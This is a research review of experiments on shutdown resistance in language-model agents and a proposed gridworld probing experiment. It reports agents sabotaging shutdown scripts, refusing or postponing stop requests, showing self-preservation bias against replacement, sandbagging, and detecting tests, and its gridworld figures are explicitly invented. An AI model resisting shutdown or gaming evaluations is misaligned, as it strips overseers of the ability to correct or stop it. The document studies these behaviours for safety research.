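Most experiments on shutdown use agents built on language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To turn one into an agent, developers connect it to a program called a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text. The off switch usually appears in the same text, as an order to stop or as a script the agent can read.

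### A switch described in words

A message such as "this machine will now shut down" states outright what will happen, unlike a picture of a red button, which doesn't show what the button does. A probe that distinguishes shutdown messages from other messages is therefore easy to train but shows little, since a program that counts words could do the same. The input alone satisfies Harding's criterion of information. It is much harder to find out whether the model applies the message to itself and whether its next action depends on that. The word "shutdown" can appear in a novel, an old log file, an order to another program or an order to the model, and only the last could stop the model.

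Researchers can hold the vocabulary constant by using matched pairs of sentences, such as "The scheduler will stop this assistant and keep the backup job" and "The scheduler will stop the backup job and keep this assistant". A probe that separates many such pairs must be detecting more than the topic. Researchers also have to vary whether the shutdown would take effect, for example by removing the computer's permission to run the shutdown script or by forging the order.

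Written shutdown orders also make interventions harder to sustain, because the order stays in the transcript and the model can read it again whenever it produces a token. If an experimenter erases the model's record of an impending shutdown at one position in the text, the model may rebuild it at later positions, much as a glowing lamp could restore the warehouse robot's record of its button.

### Sabotaged shutdown scripts

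Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research report the best-known case in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They gave agents a series of maths problems. Partway through, the agents received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow a shutdown.

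Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour to conflicting instructions. The researchers rebuilt the environment, varied the instructions, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,000 episodes with each version. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

| What the model was told | Asked for the next problem at once |
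|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The measure counts any other action as non-compliance, including reading a file or submitting answers early, so the first row does not mean that the model sabotaged 93 per cent of shutdowns. With the clarified instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. A perfect score over 1,000 episodes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

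Palisade's researchers accept much of this explanation. Their paper's title attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks, and they say they never claimed that the models had a general drive to survive. They disagree that clear instructions solve the problem, because clearer wording reduced resistance in their tests without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. Palisade's researchers add that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour.

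A reader's comment on the post raises a different objection. A model might recognise that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal but give more weight to an explicit order, so its obedience would not show that it had missed the connection. Another commenter replies that a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model protects the task it has just received, is enough to explain the results without a general tendency to preserve itself.

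Both accounts assume that the model connects the shutdown with the unfinished task, which is the conditional knowledge that worries theorists. To test this, researchers could record activations from an episode where the answers have already been submitted and patch them into a matching episode where they have not. If the model then stopped resisting, its resistance would depend on a record of unfinished work. Patching between episodes with and without the clarified instructions would separately test the effect of obedience.

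### Inserting a shutdown request into recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests shutdown in more varied situations by cutting off a transcript of an agent at work and inserting a shutdown request. It uses 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding assistants. With six requests, ten positions in each transcript and seven models, this gave 63,000 tests.

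The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the harness to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and continuing the task all counted as non-compliance. The harness blocked further task commands, so the tests measured what the models tried to do.

Non-compliance with shutdown requests was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In earlier runs on the two benchmarks, the requests arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way for the model to check them. The table compares the two versions. Its last column comes from a further test in which the researchers hid a stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, and the correct response was to keep working.

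| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
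| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature protocol usually reduced non-compliance, sometimes by a lot. But it added a named operator, a reminder and a way to check the request together, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. The hidden requests show why a low rate of resistance can mislead. A model that tracks whether its switch is real should stop only for genuine requests. Gemini rarely resisted those, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

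Some models continued even after the harness confirmed the signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses followed such a confirmation. Some of these may be misunderstandings, since in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers labelled, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

The tests measured only behaviour, but their design would suit a study of activations. A researcher with access to a model's weights could give the model two transcripts that differ only in the verdict on the signature. The current benchmark harnesses would need a small change, because every check they accept confirms the signature.

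### Why stated reasons don't establish causes

Biyani and colleagues also used a separate model to label the reasons that agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22.0 per cent. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52.1 per cent. The researchers state that these labels do not establish the agents' underlying motivation.

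The labels cover only the non-compliant responses, so they don't show whether agents that stopped expressed the same doubts equally often. If they did, the doubts would not explain why others continued. Most of the Terminal-Bench responses that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check, which would have settled whether the request was genuine. One label is for agents that blame a failed signature check, but any such explanation was false on the two benchmarks.

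Changing the shutdown request gives better evidence about why agents resist than asking them for their reasons. One of the six requests told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three datasets, which fits the view that models resist mainly to finish their work. This evidence is only suggestive, because the six requests also differ in other ways.

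Asking a model for its hidden thoughts does not reliably show what it thinks. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 scenarios, each with a safe choice that might lead to the model's shutdown and a risky choice that would protect the model but harm someone else. Each model had to write one thought for users to see and another that would supposedly stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9 per cent of its public thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. But the model wrote both at the researchers' request, and the "hidden" thought may be what it predicts a secretive AI would write. Lu and colleagues say that their method cannot establish what a model really thinks.

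### Early steering and the Jacobian lens

Researchers have steered language models' answers about shutdown since at least 2024. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Nina Rimsky and colleagues steered the model with the difference between its mean activations on positive and negative examples of a behaviour. The behaviours they tested included survival instinct and corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

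Steering experiments often use pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question with opposite answers. Subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on the other cancels out the question and leaves a direction for giving one kind of answer, such as the answer that favours survival. Steering along this direction can change the model's answers about shutdown even if the model never represents a threat to itself.

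Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) explains that the lens looks for information that a model does not output but could if asked. At the final layer, a matrix W_U converts the activations into a score for every token. Applying the same matrix to an earlier layer may give poor results, because that layer may not encode information in the same way.

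The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the final layer. Researchers compute the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t) for many prompts, where t′ is position t or a later one, and average these matrices to get J_ℓ. The scores at layer ℓ are W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ, which gives each token its own direction in that layer. Researchers then approximate the activations as a weighted sum of at most 25 of these directions.

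If a log's only reference to a shutdown is the line "the lease on this machine expires at six", a high lens score for "shutdown" would suggest that the model has inferred what will happen. The same score would be much weaker evidence of this if the log already contained the word. In both cases, the score would show that the model is ready to use the word "shutdown", but not that it represents itself as the thing that will stop. The lens could also miss a representation that the model cannot put into words.

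### A detector and a steering vector for shutdown

Farhad Davaripour combined a detector with steering in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a preprint on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The scenarios fall into four equal groups. In one group, someone is about to shut down the model, and in another, a different process. The other two contain no shutdown. Davaripour used 240 scenarios for training, 80 for validation and 192 for the final test, with different types of situation in each set. In the shutdown scenarios, the model chose between KEEP, which leaves the process running, and STOP. Every scenario appeared twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

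The detector is a set of decision trees that takes 50 numbers from three layers. Of these, 32 summarise the activations and 18 are Jacobian-lens scores for six words, including "survival" and "shutdown". In the final test, the detector found 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged eight of the 96 others. It treats the two kinds of shutdown as one class, so these results show only that it can detect the topic. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the words of the prompts alone would show how much the activations add.

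To get a steering direction, Davaripour measured how the model's preference for KEEP responds to small changes in the activations h at layer 10:

g = ∇ₕ(z_KEEP − z_STOP)

Here z is the score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. Davaripour averaged g over 24 training scenarios and both answer orders, then scaled the result to length 1 to get v. Steering replaces h with h − a‖h‖v.

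When the detector flagged a scenario and the model answered KEEP, the procedure tried five values of a, from 0.01 to 0.20. It used the smallest one that changed the answer to STOP without greatly reducing the combined probability of the two valid answers. If none worked, it left the model unchanged.

In the final test, 84 answers were eligible for steering based on the detector's output and the model's preference for KEEP. Steering changed two of them, and two of 39 in validation. It changed no decisions in scenarios without a shutdown. In the final test's shutdown scenarios, the number of answers favouring STOP rose from 76 to 78 of 192.

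### What the gradient direction can show

A direction computed from the answer's gradient should push the answer the intended way, whatever the question is about. For a small step, the preference for KEEP changes by roughly −a‖h‖(g · v), which is negative whenever the scenario's own gradient, g, points broadly the same way as the average gradient direction, v. A direction computed this way for a choice between tea and coffee would push the model towards coffee without showing why it had preferred tea.

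Averaging over both answer orders largely cancels any component that favours the letter A over the letter B, because that component has opposite signs in the two orders. The remaining direction could still represent caution, agreement with the prompt or a preference for the status quo.

Testing whether a record of shutdown drives the answer requires a direction derived from something other than the answer. For example, researchers could derive one from matched pairs that differ only in which process is to stop, then test whether that direction changes the model's choices. The lens direction for "shutdown" is another candidate, but Davaripour used the lens only for detection.

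The small effect also needs a comparison with random directions. Each eligible answer gets up to five attempts, and the procedure keeps only a successful one. If each attempt with a random direction had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of changing an answer to STOP, five attempts would change about 2.5 per cent of answers, or about two in 84. The final test also changed two.

Davaripour acknowledges the need for a matched baseline with the same number of attempts. The simplest version would put many random directions through the same procedure, with the same five strengths and the same conditions for accepting a change. If random directions almost never changed an answer, the effect of v would be more than a general disturbance, but this would still not show that v represents shutdown.

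Answer order is another reason for caution. In all four scenarios that changed, the model already preferred STOP when the answers appeared in the opposite order, so its original preference for KEEP depended on their order. A small push may have been enough to overcome a bias towards the first answer.

The low success rate is not strong evidence that the model lacks a usable record of shutdown. The intervention used only one averaged direction at the last position of one layer, which Davaripour chose based on earlier exploratory work rather than a systematic search.

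### A self-preservation vector

Lu and colleagues built a "persona vector" for self-preservation in each of three open models with about eight billion parameters. A persona vector is computed by comparing activations from responses that express a character trait with activations from responses that do not. In the survival scenarios, the models' response activations lay further along the self-preservation vector when they made risky choices than when they made safe ones.

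The researchers also found that adding the vector at every generated token made risky choices more common, and subtracting it made them less common. Large changes could harm the models' general performance. Because the effect ran in both directions, this is stronger evidence than a detector alone, but it is unclear what the vector represents.

The main problem is that the risky choice combines staying on with harming someone or breaking a rule, so a vector for general willingness to break rules could give the same results. Researchers could separate the two by adding scenarios in which staying on harms nobody, and others in which breaking a rule does not affect whether the model stays on. The results from reading activations also rely on averages over a response that already expresses the choice, so they do not show that the model represented a threat before it decided.

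The wording of the prompt also affected the choices. Qwen3-8B made the risky choice in 8.2 per cent of cases under the original prompt and 46.4 per cent when a final paragraph stressed that shutdown would stop it from fulfilling its mission. Lu and colleagues interpret the increase as stronger self-preservation, but the paragraph also tells the model to put the task first. As in the Palisade experiments, the model may have been following that instruction rather than trying to preserve itself.

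### The model's own shutdown and another's

In Davaripour's study, all four changes occurred in scenarios about the model's own shutdown. Across validation and the final test, 53 eligible answers concerned the model's own shutdown and 70 concerned another process. If the four changes had been distributed at random among these answers, the chance that all four would concern the model's own shutdown is about 3 per cent. This hints at a difference between the two kinds of scenario, but the model may simply have been closer to indifferent in some of those about its own shutdown.

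Swapping the model's role gives a better behavioural comparison. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored better on average. Each model saw the same scores twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second. This rate ranged from 3.5 to 77.7 per cent across 23 models and 1,000 scenarios.

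Such a reversal might come from role-play, since a model could argue for whichever side the prompt assigns it. To test this, the experiment included a neutral role, in which the model judged two systems other than itself. Models playing the replacement generally made the same decisions as in the neutral role, but those with the strongest bias often decided differently when they played the system in use. If they were simply arguing for their assigned side, both roles should have distorted their decisions. When the difference in scores was small, however, models in the neutral role also tended to favour the old system, so some reluctance to switch is ordinary caution.

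A low rate can also have more than one cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, but in a test with real benchmark scores it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so it may have been deferring instead of weighing the evidence.

These paired prompts would be useful for activation patching because they change the model's role while keeping the scores and the choice it faces the same. If a model represents that its own replacement is at stake, copying the relevant activations from the neutral role should bring its decision closer to the one it makes in that role.

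Models may also resist another model's shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that a general aversion to harming other agents might explain this. A direction that reduces resistance could therefore affect concern for any threatened system. Experimenters should test it on both the model's own shutdown and another model's before calling it self-preservation.

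### Refusal and obedience

Many chat models strongly tend to refuse certain requests, and this can look like a response to shutdown. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Davaripour, found a direction that mediates refusal of harmful requests in each of 13 models. It is unknown whether these directions also affect shutdown choices. Researchers could test whether a proposed shutdown direction changes refusals of unrelated requests, and whether it still affects shutdown choices after they remove the refusal direction.

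Refusals also make a low score harder to interpret. In the survival scenarios of Lu and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B refused to choose 99.6 per cent of the time. Its rate of risky choices was close to zero, but this is very weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose.

A shutdown request is itself an instruction, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that complies accepts shutdown or is only obeying. When Migliarini and colleagues explicitly told two versions of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, the share of role-dependent reversals fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent in the standard version and from 33.2 to 3.2 per cent in the version trained to reason at length. The instruction reduced the bias but did not remove it.

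A useful control is an order that interrupts the task without shutting down the model, such as "leave this bug and work on the other one". If a steering direction makes the model follow this order more readily, as well as shutdown orders, it probably affects obedience or attachment to the task. A direction that represents the off switch should have a larger effect on how the model responds to shutdown orders.

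### When the model recognises a test

Shutdown scenarios often look artificial, and a model may act differently because it detects that it is being tested. Google DeepMind used a language model to check Gemini's written reasoning for signs of this. In 33 per cent of non-compliant episodes under the original instructions, the reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure rose to 89 per cent when the instructions warned of a shutdown.

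Shutdown tests look less like evaluations when they are built from recorded conversations. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript, including the shutdown exchange, came from an evaluation. The average was 0.948 for SWE-bench, 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat, which uses recorded conversations. Real conversations from a separate collection averaged 0.807, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more artificial to these two models than ordinary use. The tested models may have detected different cues.

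Recognising a test affects some models more than others. When Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation" to the prompt, the share of scenarios in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reversed its decision fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, while the standard version hardly changed.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The probe they used in most of their experiments had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of both kinds of prompt, compared with 0.517 for a random direction. It classified 94.2 per cent of the prompts in a dataset about deliberate underperformance as tests, but only 37.04 per cent of those in a dataset about lying.

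The experimenters then told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83 per cent. The model could respond to a written cue about real use, but the probe directions gave the experimenters almost no control over that response.

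Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25 per cent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered as much as 21.8 per cent. Without that control, the better features would have looked much more specific to deception and testing than they were.

A probe meant to find an agent's representation of its off switch may instead learn to detect tests if all the shutdown prompts come from artificial tests and all the other prompts come from ordinary conversations. Researchers need both realistic and artificial examples, with and without a shutdown, and they should check that a proposed shutdown direction works in both settings.

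### A model trained to argue for its survival

Researchers could first try these methods on a model deliberately trained to resist shutdown. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on responses that argue against its shutdown or replacement, citing losses such as unfinished work and knowledge of its users. In 36 conversations about topics such as replacement and deactivation, another model rated how strongly each version defended its continued operation. The version trained on the most explicit first-person reasons scored highest.

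They also trained a version on responses that still recommended keeping the system running but gave ordinary practical reasons, without mentioning the model's stake in the outcome. Comparing the two versions' activations would test whether a method can distinguish concern about the model's own shutdown from a general case for avoiding disruption. If the same activation direction had the same effect in both versions, it would more likely represent the practical arguments they share.

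## A worked gridworld experiment and how to read a negative result

A small team could carry out the whole test with small networks in a modified version of the off-switch gridworld. Nobody appears to have run this proposed experiment, and all the results given for it are invented to show the arithmetic.

### The grid

The original gridworld gives an agent little reason to track its switch, because the switch is armed at the start of every episode. The proposed grid has three equally common kinds of episode. In armed episodes, the switch stops the agent on half of its trips through the corridor, as in the original. In disarmed episodes, the corridor is safe. In oil episodes, the switch is disarmed, but on half of the agent's trips a patch of oil takes 142 points from the agent without stopping it.

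One button disables the switch and another clears the oil. They look alike apart from a small sign, and the oil button has no effect on the switch, so it serves as the decoy. The route past either button is four steps longer than the direct route, and pressing a button takes away another 26 points. The table shows the average undiscounted return for each route.

| Episode | Direct route | Via the disabling button | Via the oil button |
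|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | −29 | 12 | −57 |
| Disarmed | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Oil | −29 | −59 | 12 |

An agent that always picks the best route averages 22 points. An agent that doesn't know which kind of episode it is in does best by always taking the direct route, which averages −5.3. Knowing the state of the corridor is worth about 27 points per episode, while reading a lamp in the original grid would add only two. A general record of danger isn't enough to earn those points, because an armed switch and an oily floor are equally bad but require different buttons.

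Discounting upsets this balance because an interruption removes points one at a time, while the oil removes them all at once. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the oil should therefore remove only about 104 points.

### A cue that the agent sees once

A symbol in the first frame shows which kind of episode the agent is in, then disappears. Each kind has two alternative symbols, so the team can train a probe on episodes with one symbol and test it on episodes with the other. The agent cannot move until step 4, when both buttons appear, and it loses no points for waiting. The frames at steps 2 and 3 are identical across a matched pair of episodes, so any difference in the activations at step 3 comes from the agent's memory of the symbol. That memory can't yet contain a route to a button, because the agent hasn't seen where the buttons are.

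Agents can learn tasks of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a network and activated by a trigger. In Colorful Memory, one of the programme's gridworlds, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. A trojaned agent turns towards the non-matching object instead if it has seen a certain pattern of wall colours. The pattern is out of view by the time the agent approaches either object, so the agent has to remember whether it saw the pattern.

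In other gridworlds, the agent observes the relevant fact directly. The grid in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) has two shutdown tiles that may each be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. The network's input includes a record of which tiles are disabled, so a probe that recovered this record would show little. Leike and colleagues built a grid in which a supervisor is present in half of all episodes and punishes the agent for taking a short cut. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent, but every frame showed whether the supervisor was there.

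The team also has to check that the input format doesn't reveal the symbol later. Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow two successive time steps at once, which would keep the symbol visible at step 2. Cullen and colleagues gave their agents the initial frame and the number of steps left until shutdown at every step. Either input would reveal the state of the switch throughout the episode.

Walls, colours and button positions change from episode to episode, while route lengths stay the same. Without this variation, the agent might learn little more than one path. When Leike and colleagues trained agents beside a lake of lava and then moved the lake's edge by one cell, A2C's average return was −78.5 and Rainbow's was −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

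For the final tests, the team needs layouts that the agent has never seen, even in rotated or reflected form. Cullen and colleagues ensured this by dividing their basic designs into training, validation and test sets before making rotated and reflected copies, and the same precaution would suit this experiment.

### Four agents and what each should do

All four agents have the same recurrent network, with a memory of 64 numbers, and the team writes down what it expects of each before testing any of them.

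Pressing the button that disables the off switch raises the A2C agent's average return in armed episodes from −29 to 12, so the agent should press it in most armed episodes and in few disarmed ones.

The Q-learning agent updates its estimates on the action that the environment executes, so it should ignore the switch. Adding a memory shouldn't change this. When the agent enters an armed interruption cell, it can't tell from its observations whether the switch will stop it on this trip. Its estimate for moving on from the cell comes only from trips on which it got through, so the estimate stays high. If the switch stopped the agent on every armed trip, it would have no such trips to learn from, and we would be less certain that it would ignore the switch. The team should update the estimates one step at a time, as Leike and colleagues did, because updates over several steps make the algorithm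 partly on-policy.

This agent should still press the oil button, because the oil takes away reward without overriding any action. If the agent presses it, the team knows that the agent can remember a symbol and act on it, so its indifference to the switch is not caused by a failure of memory.

The uninterrupted agent learns by A2C and sees the same symbols, but its switch never stops it, even in episodes marked as armed. It has a reason to remember the oil but not the switch, so any trace of the switch in its memory shows how much unneeded information a network can keep.

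The neutral agent needs a different version of the task, because its training reward, DReST, applies to choices between episode lengths. In this version, an armed switch ends the run after 15 steps unless the agent presses the disabling button, which extends the run to 30. A disarmed run always lasts 30 steps. The agent can reach a small coin within 15 steps but needs 30 to reach a larger one. Oil halves the value of the coins until the agent clears it.

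The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, 32 in the work of Cullen and colleagues, and in run i it receives

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs of the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the first run was long. In the second run, choosing long again multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5, about 0.95, and choosing short multiplies it by 0.9^−0.5, about 1.05. The team has to clear the agent's recurrent memory between runs, because otherwise the agent could alternate between long and short runs.

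A perfectly neutral agent would press the disabling button in half of all armed runs, but trained agents are less even. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality as the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length. Their deep reinforcement learning agents averaged 0.747 with the PPO algorithm and 0.769 with A2C, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.000. In a single grid with two lengths, a score of 0.769 means that the agent chooses one length about 78 per cent of the time. A press rate between 22 and 78 per cent would therefore be consistent with these results.

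| Agent | Presses disabling button when armed | Presses it when disarmed | Presses oil button when there is oil | Effect of patching "disarmed" into armed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Usually | Rarely | Usually | Fewer presses |
| Q-learning | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | None |
| Uninterrupted | Rarely | Rarely | Usually | None |
| Neutral | About half the time | Rarely | Usually | Fewer presses |

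A successful patch is not a sign of resistance to shutdown, because the neutral agent should respond to it even though it has no preference about when it stops. To distinguish the neutral agent from an A2C agent that presses only sometimes, the team can change the value of pressing. The A2C agent should stop pressing once the detour takes away more than 71 points. The neutral agent's press rate should stay about the same however valuable the larger coin is, because DReST divides what the agent collects by the most it could collect in a run of that length.

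A further version could make the neutral agent's shutdown random. The theory that Cullen and colleagues cite predicts that the agent would not press the button if pressing it lost coins however long the run lasted. In their April 2026 paper, they leave tests of neutral agents in environments with chance events to future work.

### Behaviour first

The team runs the trained A2C agent on 1,000 matched pairs of armed and disarmed episodes in new layouts. The agent presses the disabling button in 80 per cent of the armed episodes and 10 per cent of the disarmed ones. It presses the oil button in only 4 per cent of the armed episodes, so the armed symbol doesn't make it press buttons indiscriminately.

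Counting presses is more informative here than comparing returns. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the original gridworld and treats safety in it as purely behavioural, because no hidden penalty separates the safe route from the unsafe one.

The difference of 70 percentage points already shows that the agent remembers something about the symbol and acts on it. After the first frame, the two episodes in a pair look the same until the agent's actions differ, so only its memory can make its actions differ. If the team swaps the whole memory at step 3 and keeps the same random numbers, the armed press rate must fall to exactly 10 per cent. Any other result means the code has an error or the symbol reaches the network by another route.

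The agent's behaviour does not show what it remembers, which might be "the switch works", "the corridor is bad" or "look for the button with this sign". It also does not show which part of the 64 numbers carries the information, which an operator would need to know to monitor the agent.

### The probe

The team next trains a linear probe on the activations at step 3 to distinguish armed episodes from disarmed ones, and tests it on new layouts in which the other set of symbols gives the cue. Suppose the probe's AUROC is 0.97, and a probe trained on the uninterrupted agent scores 0.80. The second score would suggest that much of the information can be present in a network even when it isn't useful for the agent's task.

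The first probe might be reading only the agent's estimate of value, so the team trains a second probe to distinguish armed episodes from oil episodes. If the second probe scores 0.94, the memory contains more than an estimate of how bad the corridor is. Position and recent actions can't explain either probe's score, because the agent has not yet moved.

To get the direction v for the patch, the team takes the difference between the means for armed and disarmed episodes in the training layouts and scales it to length 1.

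### The patch

The team now reruns each armed episode. From step 3 onwards, it sets the component of the memory along v to the value from the matching disarmed run. Once the two runs diverge, it uses the average value across disarmed runs at the same step. The patch stays in place while the agent acts, so this is a closed-loop test.

The press rate falls from 80 to 31 per cent. The share of the effect that passes through v is

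(80 − 31) / (80 − 10) = 49/70 = 70 per cent

A random patch changes the memory by the same amount in a random direction, with a new direction for each episode. It lowers the rate to 78 per cent, which gives

(80 − 78) / (80 − 10) = 2/70 ≈ 3 per cent

With 1,000 episodes in each condition, the two-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the random patch may have had no effect. The 49-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

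The share depends on the scale. In log-odds, the press rates of 80, 31 and 10 per cent become 1.39, −0.80 and −2.20, and the share is 61 per cent. The team should choose one scale in advance. On either scale, the patched agent still presses more often than in disarmed episodes, so some of the information must lie outside v. The team could train a second probe after removing v to look for the rest.

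### Controls for the patch

The first alternative to rule out is that v represents only how dangerous the corridor is. To test this, the team can copy the component along v from an oil episode into an armed one. The two hazards are equally bad, so if the alternative is right, the copy should change almost nothing. Suppose instead that the rate falls by 44 points to 36 per cent. That is about nine-tenths of the original 49-point drop, so most of the patch's effect comes from something that distinguishes the switch from the oil.

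The reverse patch copies the armed value into disarmed episodes. A rise from 10 to 62 per cent would be 74 per cent of the difference between disarmed and armed episodes, and general damage is unlikely to cause such a rise. More presses of the oil button would count against the interpretation.

To check whether the patch causes general damage, the team can turn off the interruption for these runs and measure how often the agent reaches the goal. With the interruption on, a patched agent that walks into an armed corridor will be stuck there half the time, so it will reach the goal less often even if the patch has harmed nothing. Turning the interruption off leaves every frame before the corridor unchanged.

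### Ten training runs for each agent

These numbers describe one trained network, and another training run may produce a different network. The team should therefore train ten agents of each type from different random seeds and repeat every step for each agent. This includes constructing v, because the same direction will not represent the same thing in two separately trained networks.

Suppose the ten A2C agents have an average share of 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The standard error is 12/√10, or 3.8 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. Pooling all 10,000 episodes would give a much narrower interval, but it would treat episodes from one network as if they came from separate training runs.

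Training may affect the behaviour more than the random seed does. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes simulated agents that can switch off a supervisor who interrupts them. In one test, the agents from all five seeds in each group with a "STOP" training condition often switched her off. In the groups trained with corrections, the probability of switching her off rounded to zero. If results for the A2C agent varied widely between seeds, that would suggest that some of the networks had not finished learning the task.

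In some runs the agent will fail to learn, and Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their runs. The team should set its exclusion rule beforehand and base it on oil episodes, for instance by requiring the agent to press the oil button in at least 70 per cent of them. A rule based on the switch would remove the agents that contradict the prediction.

### When the search finds nothing

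The Q-learning and uninterrupted agents should press the disabling button equally rarely in armed and disarmed episodes. The share is then undefined for them because its denominator is zero, so the team has to report the change in percentage points instead. The team can also compare the action probabilities at every step of a matched pair. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the symbol has no overall effect on the agent's choices in these layouts, although two opposite effects could still be cancelling out.

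The meaning of a failed search depends on whether behaviour differs between the two conditions.

| Behaviour differs | Probe succeeds | Patch changes behaviour | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent's choices depend on this direction |
| Yes | Yes | No | The choices depend on information stored elsewhere |
| Yes | No | No | The search has missed something that must be in memory |
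| No | Yes | No | The agent stores the information but does not use it here |
| No | No | No | Several explanations remain |

In the last case, the network may have no record of the switch. Training did not reward keeping one, and the memory may no longer hold the symbol by step 3.

The record may also exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, for instance because its sign changes from layout to layout. A probe with a hidden layer could detect this, but it would need a control task to rule out memorisation by the probe. The record may also be spread over all 64 numbers, so that removing any one of them has little effect. The team can look for such a record by swapping larger and larger parts of the memory, but this works only if the record affects an output they can measure.

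The team may instead have looked in the wrong layer or at the wrong moment. The network could hold the information at step 2 and lose it by step 3, or combine it with the rest of the picture only when the buttons appear. Probing three layers at ten steps covers more possibilities but makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the 30 probes has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the probes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent. The team should pick the best layer and step on one set of episodes and test that choice on another.

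Finally, there may be too few test examples. Suppose a probe is right 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On 100 test states, it needs at least 59 correct answers to beat guessing at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and it will get fewer than that about 38 per cent of the time. On 1,000 test states from separate episodes, it will almost always beat guessing at that level.

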